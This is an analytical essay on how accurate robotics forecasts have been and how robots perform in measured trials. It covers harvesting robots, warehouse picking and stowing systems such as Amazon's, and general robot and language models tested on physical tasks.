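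There was reason to doubt ABI Research's forecast of 4 million warehouse robots in 2019. Eleven months earlier, ABI's *Commercial and Collaborative Robot Shipments in E-Commerce Fulfillment to Increase Twenty-Fold* (2018) had forecast shipments of 443,000 robots in 2026, twenty times the 2018 level. With steady growth between those two years, shipments from 2018 to 2025 would total about 930,000. That forecast covered only online orders, but other warehouse work seems unlikely to have accounted for another 3 million robots. By 2021, ABI expected shipments of mobile robots to warehouses to pass 500,000 a year only in 2030, according to *Over Half Million Mobile Robots to be Shipped to Warehouses Globally*.

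### Forecasts that keep moving

In October 2021, the managing director of Interact Analysis forecast that 860,000 mobile robots, worth $18 billion, would ship in 2025 (Sharma, 2021, *Mobile robots rapidly mainstreaming*). Sales in 2024 were just under $5 billion, according to CFO Dive. By early 2026 the firm expected sales of $14 billion in 2030, less than it had originally forecast for 2025.

In December 2022 the firm expected 4 million mobile robots to be in use by the end of 2027, five years away. In December 2024 it expected a similar number, 4.2 million, by the end of 2030, six years away.

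The firm has given a reason for each cut. In 2022 average revenue per robot had fallen by 22%, more than it expected. In 2024 it pointed to inflation, interest rates, elections and wars, and in 2025 to American tariffs. These are all plausible, and nobody could have predicted the tariffs in 2021. But a forecaster who uses all the available information should raise forecasts about as often as lower them, because any cut that is predictable ought to be in the forecast already:

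E[next forecast | present information] = present forecast

Interact Analysis lowered its outlook in 2022, 2024, 2025 and early 2026. If cuts and increases were equally likely, the chance of four cuts in a row would be one in sixteen. That alone is weak evidence of bias, but it fits the firm's own account of its mistakes.

Sharma (2025), in *Interact Analysis slashes its mobile robot outlook amid tariff uncertainty*, attributed much of the 2025 forecast reduction to changes in how the firm measured and predicted demand. After checking each manufacturer's sales, Interact Analysis cut its estimates for 2024 and earlier years by 8%. It had assumed that many other companies would start selling robots that meet human pickers at the shelves, but Locus still dominated that market. It had also overestimated how many sites would want mobile order-fulfillment robots. The busiest warehouses often do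 better with fixed machinery, and in some countries robots were not getting cheap enough to compete with manual labor.

Few research firms explain their errors this openly, and they have little reason to. WinterGreen charged $7,800 for its farm-robot report. The likely buyers are robot makers and their investors, who can use a large forecast in a sales pitch but not a small one. Even if every analyst is honest, the largest forecasts get quoted most. Buyers also pay when the report comes out, years before anyone can check its forecasts.

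The trade body, IFR, also has an interest in optimism, and its record is mixed. In 2020 it thought that sales of logistics robots could grow by 40% or more a year, but under the new classification they grew by 11% that year. Its 2016 forecast, however, was too low. It predicted sales of 175,000 logistics robots over the four years to 2019, but makers sold about 95,000, more than half that number, in the first two years, and the market kept growing.

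### Harvesting start-ups

Start-ups ought to know more about their own products than an analyst does, but they also have a stronger reason to forecast an early launch. Suppose investors want a 30% annual return and expect a fruit-picking company to be worth $100 million once its robot is on sale. If that takes three years, the company is worth about $46 million to them today. If it takes eight years, it is worth about $12 million, so a founder who admits to a five-year delay lowers the company's value by almost three-quarters.

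Companies would often announce dates that are too early even if every founder were sincere. If ten teams each need eight years to build their robots, and their honest estimates range from four years to twelve, investors are most likely to fund the team that estimates four. The public then hears mainly from the funded teams, whose dates are too early on average.

Abundant Robotics, a California company whose machine sucked apples off the tree through a tube, was nearly right about when the machine would be able to do the job, but wrong to expect it on the market by then. In 2017 the company raised $10 million in a round led by Google's venture capital arm, which brought its total to about $12 million, and it hoped to have a picker on the market within about two years. In 2019 its prototypes picked apples commercially in New Zealand, for a grower whose parent company had invested in Abundant.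 The company closed in 2021, and its chief executive, Dan Steere, said it had not been able to raise enough money to finish and launch a production model.

Growers acquired other fruit-picking robot companies or their technology. In 2021, AppHarvest, which ran large greenhouses in Kentucky, agreed to pay about $60 million for Root AI, the maker of a tomato-picking robot. AppHarvest went bankrupt in 2023. In 2025, the indoor strawberry grower Oishii took over the technology of Tortuga AgTech, a Colorado company with a strawberry-picking robot. Such sales may repay some investors, but they can make the robots unavailable to other growers.

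IFR observed in 2021 that many young service-robot companies disappear as soon as they emerge. Some find a buyer, while others never develop a product they can sell or develop one with too little demand. The companies still trading are therefore a poor guide to how reliable start-up timetables are.

### Tesla, Walmart and Amazon

Large companies can survive a missed date, so their forecasts remain on record. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given a series of dates for Optimus, a humanoid robot that he expects to do factory work and eventually most other physical jobs.

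| Date of statement | Milestone | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Start of production | "Hopefully" 2023 | Missed |
| July 2024 | Useful robots in low-volume production for Tesla's own use | 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots doing useful work | End of 2025 | Missed |

In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it to any significant extent. His forecast of a demonstration had come true, but his forecasts for the steps after it had not, a pattern Brooks had warned about. Tesla's internal plan at the start of 2025 was for about 10,000 robots that year. Makers worldwide sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to IFR, and many humanoids in use still needed a remote human operator.

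Walmart was much more accurate. In April 2023 it told investors that by the end of January 2026, automation would serve about 65% of its stores and about 55% of the volume in its online fulfillment centers would move through automated facilities. In November 2025 it reported that about 60% of its US stores were receiving some freight from automated distribution centers and that more than half of its fulfillment-center volume was automated. Both figures were within about five percentage points of their targets. The store target was fairly easy to meet, because a store counts even if only part of its freight comes from an automated center, and people still unload the trucks and fill the shelves.

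Walmart also had far more control over the result than Tesla or Abundant did. It was installing machines that already worked, and in 2022 it had agreed with the supplier Symbotic to put them in all 42 of its regional distribution centers, so its forecast was close to a construction schedule. Musk's forecast depended on engineers solving problems that nobody had solved, and Abundant's depended on money that investors had not yet agreed to provide.

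Amazon's best-known forecast was cautious. In May 2019 Scott Anderson, who directed robotics in the company's fulfillment operations, told reporters touring a Baltimore warehouse that full automation, with machines handling an order from start to finish, was at least ten years away. He described the technology then available as very limited. Seven and a half years later Amazon has more than a million robots, but people still work alongside them. In 2025 Sharma thought full automation was still several decades away.

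Anderson knew what Amazon's robots could do, and he wasn't selling any. But he had a reason to sound cautious, because Amazon employed many warehouse workers and was facing questions about whether it planned to replace them. His forecast has held so far, but it is a "no earlier than" prediction, like most of Brooks's, and the period it covers runs until 2029.

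## Field trials of harvesting robots

Companies that announce launch dates for harvesting robots usually don't say what share of the ripe fruit the robots pick, how fast they work or how much fruit they damage. Researchers publish these figures from trials, but the results depend heavily on which plants they choose. One pepper robot picked 79% of the fruit in a laboratory but no more than 6% in an ordinary commercial crop.

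### From the camera to the bin

Bac (2015), in *Improving obstacle awareness for robotic harvesting of sweet-pepper*, divides robotic harvesting into eight functions: detecting a fruit, judging its ripeness and position, locating obstacles, choosing where to grip and cut, approaching the fruit, detaching it, placing it in a bin and moving along the row.

Ripeness is partly a commercial judgment. In March and April, growers count a sweet pepper as ripe only when more than 80% of its surface has colored, but from May they accept 50%. To locate a fruit, the robot also needs to know how far away the fruit is. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose camera measures distance by timing how long light takes to return from each point. The robot picks with a suction cup, which can hold an apple even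 when it is 1.5 cm off center, so a rough estimate of the apple's center is enough. A robot that cuts the stem has to find the stem as well.

Leaves usually block the path to the fruit. People push a leaf aside without thinking but take care around the main stem, because damaging it reduces the plant's later crop. Bac knew of no earlier robot that could make this distinction. Among 46 robots that had to work around obstacles, Bac found descriptions of how the robot located the obstacles for only two.

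In *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design for Cherry Tomato* (2026), Bhourji, Kaur and colleagues attached a force sensor to a person's finger and used the measurements to program a robot. The robot detaches a cherry tomato by gripping it with about the force needed to hold up a 400-gram weight, twisting it by 45 degrees and pulling gently. In their simulation, one pick took 8.4 seconds. Gripping, twisting and pulling took about one second, and the arm spent seven seconds reaching for the tomato, carrying it to the bin and returning, so a faster gripper alone would save very little time.

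Small losses at each step of a robotic harvest compound. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026) reports these losses for 144 attempts to harvest lettuce in a Texas research greenhouse.

| Step | Lettuces left | Success at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 144 | |
| Reached | 136 | 94% |
| Cut | 124 | 91% |
| Held after cutting | 111 | 90% |
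| Released into the basket | 108 | 97% |

The robot completed 75% of its attempts, although each step succeeded at least 89% of the time. The 75% figure excludes lettuces that the camera missed. If the camera had found 95% of the lettuces, the robot would have harvested 71% of them all.

Retrying recovers some of the fruit missed on the first attempt. If every attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, two attempts would pick 96% of the fruit. The real gain is probably smaller, because the leaf or wire that spoiled the first attempt is often still in the way. Retries also take time, though a robot can save some of it by detecting a failure early. The strawberry robot in *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) monitors the berry with a small camera. A full cycle normally takes 10.8 seconds, but only 6.5 seconds if the robot detects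 the berry slipping and stops early.

### Fifty robots in three decades

Bac's thesis includes a review of 50 robots for harvesting fruit, vegetables and flowers, covering the three decades to 2012. Bac and three colleagues first published the review in 2014. Most projects reported only some of the results, so each average below comes from a different group of robots.

| Measure | Average | Range | Robots with a figure |
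|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit located | 85% | 59–100% | 19 |
| Located fruit detached | 75% | 42–93% | 20 |
| Ripe fruit harvested | 66% | 40–86% | 11 |
| Fruit damaged | 5% | 0–13% | 10 |
| Cycle time | 33 seconds | 1–227 seconds | 28 |

A melon robot had the best harvest success rate, 86%, in its builders' test on about 400 melons. It located 94% of the ripe melons and detached 92% of those. Melons lie on open ground, where a camera can view them from above, and the robot blew leaves aside with air. This was the only project that reported every measure in the review.

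Bac and the other reviewers found that performance had not improved over the three decades, except for a rising trend in detachment. The evidence for this is thin, because only one robot from the first decade had a published harvest success rate, compared with six from the second and four from the third, and the robots were harvesting different crops. These figures could easily hide a real improvement. None of the 50 robots reached the market. Elsewhere in the thesis, Bac mentions one harvesting robot for such crops that had gone on sale, a strawberry picker that the Spanish company Agrobot launched in 2012.

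The averages allow a rough estimate of how much a robot could pick. If each attempt took 33 seconds and 66% of attempts succeeded, the robot would pick

3,600 / 33 × 0.66 = 72 fruit an hour

This estimate is probably too low because it deducts for failed attempts twice. The review's definition of cycle time already includes the time lost to them. Without the second deduction, the figure is 109 fruit an hour. The average cycle time is also a poor guide to a typical robot because three very slow machines, for cucumbers, tomatoes and gerbera flowers, had cycle times of between 124 and 227 seconds. The median of the 28 cycle times in the review is about 14 seconds, which gives roughly 260 fruit an hour.

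People pick apples much faster than robots do. *Automation and robotics in the cultivation of pome fruit* (Verbiest, Ruysen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that harvesting a hectare of apples takes about 216 hours of work, even with platforms to stand on. With the paper's assumed crop of 50 tonnes, each worker picks about 230 kg an hour, or roughly one apple every three seconds if an apple weighs 200 grams. The estimate is based on standard times for each movement, which the researchers had checked with five growers but not yet in field tests.

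*A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) gives human pickers' best speed as 1.2 seconds a berry, which they can keep up for at most four hours. The paper's own robot took 5.56 seconds a berry in an indoor demonstration. According to the paper, a robot taking six seconds would match a person if it worked 20 hours a day, since both would pick 12,000 berries. This assumes that the person stops after four hours and that the robot never misses. A robot that succeeded in 66% of its attempts would need to make one every four seconds to pick as many.

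Comparing fruit per hour across different crops can be misleading. The melon robot took 15 seconds a melon. If a melon weighs 1.5 kg and a strawberry 20 grams, the robot gathered 360 kg an hour, while the fastest strawberry picker gathers 60 kg, yet the robot was no better than a person at picking melons. A fair comparison needs a person and a robot working in the same crop and must include the fruit each leaves behind. Two of the apple robots in the review, from 1987 and 1993, had cycle times of 3 and 2.4 seconds, about as fast as a person, but one harvested only about half of the apples and the other detached 42%.

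### Prepared plants and commercial crops

The pepper robot that did much worse in the greenhouse than in the laboratory came from CROPS, a European research project. *Sweet-Pepper Harvesting Robot* (Hemming, Bontsema and colleagues, 2014) covers both sets of tests. In the laboratory in 2013, the robot detected 189 of 194 peppers, reached 167 and picked 154. Some of the peppers were plastic, and the gripper had no knife, so the robot did not have to cut stems. In 2014 the team tested an improved version in a commercial greenhouse in the Netherlands, using two grippers that could both cut.

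| Gripper | Ordinary crop | After workers removed leaves and clustered fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible fingers | 6% | 26% |
| Lip-shaped | 2% | 33% |

Each test involved only about 40 to 50 peppers, so the success rates of 6% and 2% probably represent three peppers and one. The robot took 94 seconds per pepper, while the project had calculated that it would need to take six seconds to be profitable. The project's planned results included a "selective sweet pepper harvester with 90-95% success rate".

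The cameras viewed the plants from only one position, so better control of the arm could not have closed the gap. Hemming and colleagues cite an analysis in which 69% of the peppers were detectable from one viewpoint and 97% from three. The team also had to leave out some of the project's more advanced software, which was unstable or not ready in time, and slowed the arm for safety. The 2014 result therefore fairly measures the machine as built but underestimates what the project's technology could do.

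The follow-up project, SWEEPER, tested a new robot on 262 peppers. The robot harvested 61% when the crop was prepared to suit it best and 18% in normal commercial conditions, taking 24 seconds a pepper. This was a large improvement on the earlier project, but success still depended heavily on preparing the crop.

Tests on prepared plants help engineers find faults, because if a robot fails with almost nothing in its way, the leaves are not to blame. In *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026), the robot tried to harvest real peppers hung by strings from artificial plants. It succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 92% in simulation. In 13 of the 17 failures, the blade passed slightly above or below the stem. Engineers can correct that, but they would still not know how often the robot would find a pepper among real leaves.

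A trial on a prepared crop can be realistic if growers are willing to prepare all their plants the same way. Growers already train many apple trees into flat walls of fruit, which helps human pickers too. Removing leaves by hand before the robot arrives is less promising, because it replaces one manual job with another.

### What learned vision changed

The 2014 pepper robot's software treated a patch of red in the image as a ripe pepper if it was large enough and had the right shape. Methods based on color are sensitive to changes in light. An Italian orange-picking robot in Bac's review had a harvest success rate of 85% under cloud but 52% when the sun was low.

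More recent robots use models trained on large numbers of images to recognize fruit. Zhu and colleagues combined two general-purpose vision models, one that finds objects matching a written description and one that traces their outlines, and fine-tuned the second for their task. Their robot no longer had the camera-exposure failures that had affected its predecessor outdoors, although it still carried a sunshade. It continued to miss apples behind dense leaves or wires. When only a small part of an apple was visible, the software either missed it or put its center in the wrong place.

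One laboratory's results over several years are better evidence of progress than averages from different crops. Its single-arm apple robot picked 52% of the fruit in a field trial published in 2022, and a later version picked between 65% and 82%, depending on the orchard. The two-arm robot in *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) picked 80.7% of the apples it attempted in one orchard and 79.7% in another, including those it got on a second or later try. The 2026 version succeeded in 80.0% of individual attempts, a harder standard. The changes included new motors, smoother movements and a twisting action to break the stem, as well as better vision.

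Learned control of the arm is less mature. *HarvestPoint-ACT*, a 2026 paper, compares five learned methods on a mock-up of a tree with artificial fruit. Four of them reached the chosen fruit in 76% to 84% of attempts but never completed a pick, so a video showing only the reach could have made them look promising. The fifth, which the researchers gave an explicit target point on the fruit, picked it in 88% of attempts.

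### Recent trials in detail

Most of the recent trials are small. The tomato robot in *A Novel Approach to Tomato Harvesting Using a Hybrid Gripper* (2025) succeeded in eight of ten laboratory picks. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The blueberry robot in *CLASP* (2026) harvests whole clusters, and the researchers tried it on 25 of them at a university farm in Georgia. They also lined up the gripper by hand to test it separately from the cameras and arm. It collected 32 berries a minute, 90% of them ripe, while a person collected 55 a minute, 98% of them ripe.

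The table shows five of the 2026 trials, starting with those in commercial crops.

| Crop | Test conditions | Success | Cycle time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Two commercial orchards | 80.0% of 1,738 attempts | 7.5 seconds per arm | Zhu and colleagues |
| Cherry tomatoes | Commercial greenhouse | 85% or 92% of 50 attempts | 8.4 seconds | Bhourji and colleagues |
| Blueberries | University research farm | 23 of 25 clusters | Not comparable, as it picks clusters | *CLASP* |
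| Bell peppers | Artificial plants indoors | 30 of 47 attempts | 69 seconds | *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* |
| Artificial fruit | Mock-up of a tree | 88% of attempts | 21.5 seconds, successful picks only | *HarvestPoint-ACT* |

These success rates are not directly comparable with the 66% in Bac's review. The review counted harvested fruit as a share of all the ripe fruit on the plants, while the recent trials count successes as a share of attempts. A robot that attempted only the easiest half of the ripe fruit and never failed would score 100% on the trials' measure and 50% on the review's.

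Bhourji and colleagues give the success rate of the cherry tomato trial as 85% in most of their paper but 92% in one place. The robot made 50 attempts, so 92% would mean 46 successes, but 85% would mean 42.5, which is impossible if each attempt either succeeded or failed. They report damage to 2% of the fruit, or one tomato if they counted all 50 attempts. The trial is encouraging because cherry tomatoes grow in tight clusters and the robot picked them in a working greenhouse. But 50 picks would take only about seven minutes at the reported speed, so the trial doesn't show how the robot would perform over a whole day.

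Damage is harder to judge than success because many trial reports omit it and some of it appears only later. Of 47 fruit-harvesting robots from the two decades to 2020, only 13 had a published damage rate, and for eight of those it was at least 10%. Zhu and colleagues, who checked their apples unusually thoroughly, found that 91% of those picked by the robot earned the top US grade right after picking, compared with 98% of apples that people had picked and put through the same conveyors. The difference came entirely from one variety, Pink Lady.

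They then kept apples of another variety in cold storage for a month:

| Picked by | Bruised | Punctured | Missing stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, slower setting | 4.9% | 19.1% | 34.0% |
| Robot, faster setting | 2.4% | 11.8% | 33.9% |
| Hand | 1.3% | 6.5% | Not measured |

The paper's summary mentions the low bruising but not the punctures or missing stems. The conveyors caused some of the punctures, since 10.4% of hand-picked apples sent through them were also punctured. Punctures could matter a great deal to a grower who sells fresh fruit, so the bruising figure alone understates how much the robot damaged the apples.

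### From a trial to a day's work

The apple trial is the strongest of these tests because it was large and took place in commercial orchards. It shows that the robot can pick apples from trees that growers had trained for their own purposes, but not that it is ready for routine paid work. The researchers tested about 250 trees in four sessions and left out some of the stops because they were still adjusting the machine, whereas a grower would have to count the hours spent on adjustments.

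Growers would also want to know how much fruit the robot left on the trees, how often it broke down and how many people it needed. A robot that did well on these measures might still never become a product. By 2020 a few company prototypes were about as fast as human pickers. One was Abundant Robotics' apple robot, but the company closed in 2021 without putting it on the market.

Zhu and colleagues report a cycle time of 7.53 seconds and 80% success, which works out to roughly 380 apples an hour for each arm, or 765 for two arms if neither ever waited for the other. In field tests of the laboratory's previous two-arm robot, the second arm cut the average time per attempt from 8.29 seconds to 5.97, compared with about 4.1 if the arms had never had to wait. The newer robot coordinates its arms better, and it came close to the ideal in indoor tests without real fruit.

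Moving between trees causes a bigger loss. The robot made 1,738 attempts at 195 stops, or about nine attempts and seven apples per stop. Nine attempts take 34 seconds with both arms working constantly. An operator then has to drive the tractor forward and realign the platform. If this takes 30 seconds, output falls to about 400 apples an hour, roughly a third of what Verbiest and colleagues' figures imply for one person picking by hand.

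## Tests of robot picking in warehouses

A warehouse robot has to handle a far wider range of objects than a fruit-picking robot, though it doesn't have to drive from tree to tree or cope with changing sunlight. An Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products. New ones arrive all the time, so engineers can't count on having accurate measurements of each product in advance.

### Awkward products and the cost of failure

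Many warehouse robots lift products by suction, which needs only one good area of contact. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes the products that are still hard for Amazon's suction robots to pick from untidy piles. Plastic bags and plush toys change shape as they are lifted. Bottles, buckets and rolls of tape have few flat surfaces for a suction cup to hold. Some transparent containers are also difficult, as is a tub of protein powder, which is both round and heavy. A bad pick can also tear plastic packaging or open a box full of smaller items.

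These robots can start with whichever object looks easiest. That gives them an advantage over order-picking robots, which have to find a particular product even if others are lying on top of it.

A warehouse can tolerate few failures because a worker has to deal with any that the robot cannot put right. If a robot attempts n picks an hour, succeeds with probability p, and cannot recover by itself from a share r of its failures, then

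interventions per hour = n × (1 − p) × r

The table assumes 600 picks an hour, a worker for every failure (r = 1), and one minute to fix each one.

| Success rate | Interventions an hour | Worker's time per robot each hour | Robots per worker, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 99% | 6 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 36 seconds | 100 |

Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% cuts the labor of handling failures by four-fifths. One worker could look after fewer robots than the failure rate alone implies, since two may need help at once. Failures also slow the robot. If each pick takes six seconds and each failure stops the robot for a minute, a robot with a 95% success rate makes about 400 attempts an hour instead of 600.

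Recovering from failures can help as much as avoiding them. A robot with a 95% success rate that detects its failures and corrects nine out of ten of them needs help only three times an hour.

### The Amazon contests

Amazon ran a picking contest each year from 2015 to 2017. The 2015 contest, in Seattle, was much easier than real warehouse work. The robots picked from only the twelve middle bins of a shelf unit, the products stood loosely side by side, and a computer file listed what was in each bin. A robot earned 10 points for taking a product that was alone in its bin and up to 20, plus small bonuses, for one that shared its bin with others. It lost points for dropping or damaging a product or taking the wrong one. The maximum score was 190.

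| Team | Score | Correct products | Wrong products | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBO (Technical University of Berlin) | 148 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| MIT | 88 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Grizzly (Oakland University and Dataspeed) | 35 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The other 23 teams combined | – | 16 | 5 | 2 |

The 26 teams picked 36 correct products in total, the same number that three robots would have picked with perfect runs. Half of the teams scored no points. Many of the problems had little to do with grasping. One robot wound its vacuum hose around its arm because its software had not accounted for the hose in the position the robot was assigned. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the overhead lights.

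A few weeks later, Correll and colleagues, who included two of the organizers and the leaders of several teams, surveyed the 26 teams, and 25 replied. The teams ranked seeing and recognizing the products as the hardest part, followed closely by grasping. The winning robot gripped products only by suction. It used its camera and its pressure and force sensors to correct its movements as it went, and had no software for planning a whole path in advance.

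Correll and colleagues estimated that the best robot picked about 30 products an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person doing a harder version of the job handled about 400 an hour with very few errors. They still thought this kind of work could "believably be automated using existing or near-future technologies", perhaps sooner than many other jobs. But they also wrote that automating it in industry would probably require substantial scientific progress, which makes the forecast hard to score. Taking "near future" to mean ten years, they were right if they meant that robots would handle some products in working warehouses, but too optimistic if they meant that robots would take over picking from shelves.

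For the 2016 contest, in Leipzig, the organizers put up to ten products in a bin, some of them touching or partly hidden, and cut the time for twelve picks from 20 minutes to 15. They also added a stowing task, in which the robot put products onto the shelves. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (Kumar, Majumder and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot that came fifth in stowing. The team reports that it could pick two or three objects a minute, or 120 to 180 an hour. That is at least four times the pace of the 2015 winner, but it is not a contest result. The vision software recognized about 90% of objects correctly, so misidentification alone would cause about 60 errors in an hour of 600 picks.

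The 2017 winner, Cartman, was a low-cost machine that moved its gripper along straight rails instead of using a jointed arm. Its win, like the success of suction in 2015, suggests that a robot built for the job can do better than one built to resemble a person. But the contests used only tens of different products, and a robot that can tell 40 known products apart may be of little use in a warehouse that stocks a million.

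### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's later robots have made far more picks than all the contest teams together. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their software on about 430,000 picks from a working installation, with about 11 successes for every failure. If these records are typical, the robots succeeded about 92% of the time, which would mean 50 failures an hour at 600 picks an hour. A robot that simply misses an item can usually try again.

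Packages are easier to pick because they are mostly boxes and envelopes. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, software that fine-tunes each pick reduced missed picks by 0.43 percentage points, or 19.25%, so the share must have fallen from about 2.2% to 1.8%. These rates exclude some errors, such as lifting two packages at once.

The most detailed figures are for the stowing robot in *Stow*, one of Amazon's touch-sensing Vulcan machines. Stowing is the reverse of picking but shares many of its difficulties, because the fabric bins are crowded and have elastic bands across the front. Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year.

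A worker checks the products, takes out any that the robots can't handle, such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robots. Software matches each product to a bin where it should fit. A device pulls the bin's elastic bands aside while the robot's gripper holds the product between two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts. If there isn't enough room, the robot slides a thin metal plank into the bin and pushes the contents to one side, using force sensors to control how hard it pushes. The conveyor belts then feed the product into the gap.

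Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Product stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Product not stowed, but still safely in the gripper | 9.3% |
| Product fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| Other problem, such as a product sticking out of the bin | 0.8% |
| Product damaged | 0.2% |

About two-thirds of the failures only delayed the work, because the robot could send the product back and try again later. A worker had to sort out the other third, or 4.8% of all attempts. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 products an hour on average. At that rate a robot would make about 260 attempts an hour and need help about 13 times, or once every five minutes.

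People working on the same floor stowed 243 products an hour, so the robots were 8% slower. The labor saving could still be large, because three robots fed by one worker would stow 672 products an hour, 2.8 times as many as a person stowing by hand. But the three robots would also create about 38 problems an hour, and fixing those would reduce the saving.

The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts when it could put the product straight into the bin or on top of another product, but in only 67% when it first had to push the contents aside. Products fell most often because the elastic bands had not opened fully and could catch the product and fling it back out. Soft products also caused problems, and one bagged toy bent over the edge of the bin and slid to the floor. Books were prone to damage because their pages could catch on a neighboring product and fold back.

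Amazon's target was for the robot to stow 80% of the products in the warehouse, at 300 an hour. Even if it reached the 80% and succeeded as often as it did in the 100,000 attempts, it would stow only about 69% of all the products on the first try. In a separate test, one station stowed 308 products an hour, and 326 with software that had learned from earlier attempts to predict which were likely to succeed.

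### General robot models

Engineers built the stowing robot for a single job. Several companies are now training general models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, so that the same software can do many jobs on different robots. If this works, a warehouse could give a robot a new task without paying for years of engineering.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced such a model, which Parada called the company's most capable so far in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A humanoid robot using the model picked and packed car parts for Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the robot worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placing them in the right containers. A second model kept track of the overall job.

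This task is close to order picking, and the robot did it in a real factory, but metal brackets are rigid and vary far less than the goods in a warehouse. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many picks the robot attempted, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked. The number of attempts matters because with 24 successes out of 25, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 95% and 97%. Even a true rate of 96% means an average of one failure every 25 picks, which would be too many for a fast line unless the robot could correct most of them.

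Google DeepMind's results on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from zero for the earlier model it was compared with. It took a hanging mug down and put it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from zero. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for the previous generation, Gemini Robotics 2, of 76% for picking things up from a shelf, 68% from a table and 46% from the floor.

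Language models not built specifically for robots can now control them too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested several models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep its notes and code for ten scored attempts in new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

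Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across the tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of the successes, and on the other six it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Loading dishes and soft clothes is closer to handling mixed stock than playing a piano is, so the overall score probably overstates how ready the models are for warehouse work.

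It is unclear whether general language models are already better at handling objects than models trained for robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which GPT-6 Astra beat the best dedicated robot models. In another simulated test, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Astra and three other language models followed instructions and understood space better than a dedicated model, but did worse at tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One language model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold it by the handles, the model lifted it without trouble.

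Results also depend on how engineers connect a language model to the robot. Anthropic's researchers found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had learned to move the robot. An order-picking system could use that arrangement, with a language model deciding what to do about an unfamiliar product and a faster program making the movements.

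Speed is still a serious obstacle. In one part of the test that 新智元 describes, a task took 32.5 minutes on average, while a person in a warehouse picks a product about every nine seconds. The essay *Robot-Use Agents*, on a website at MIT, attributes delays between commands to the models' slow reasoning and to internet connections, and its author expects engineers to overcome both.

Robots are improving quickly, so these results may soon be out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that at this pace the top system will, within a year, complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one prominent test that uses real robots, taking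 minutes and costing about $12 per task. That would be a major advance in capability, but $12 is far more than a warehouse would pay to have one product picked. An 80% success rate is also far too low for unattended work, because a robot making 600 picks an hour would fail 120 times an hour.

### Whether dexterity requires touch

In 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the makers of humanoid robots were collecting the wrong data. They film people doing tasks, or have people operate robots by remote control, and train models to copy the movements. But human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips fumble at jobs as simple as lighting a match. He also argued that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers had spent decades learning to record and prepare those signals, and that they had no comparable experience with touch. He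 concluded that more video would not make humanoids dexterous, however much companies spent on it.

The best evidence against Brooks comes from robots that do delicate work using only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoids says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both without force sensing, using a model trained on recordings of people operating them by remote control hundreds of times. The designer says he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

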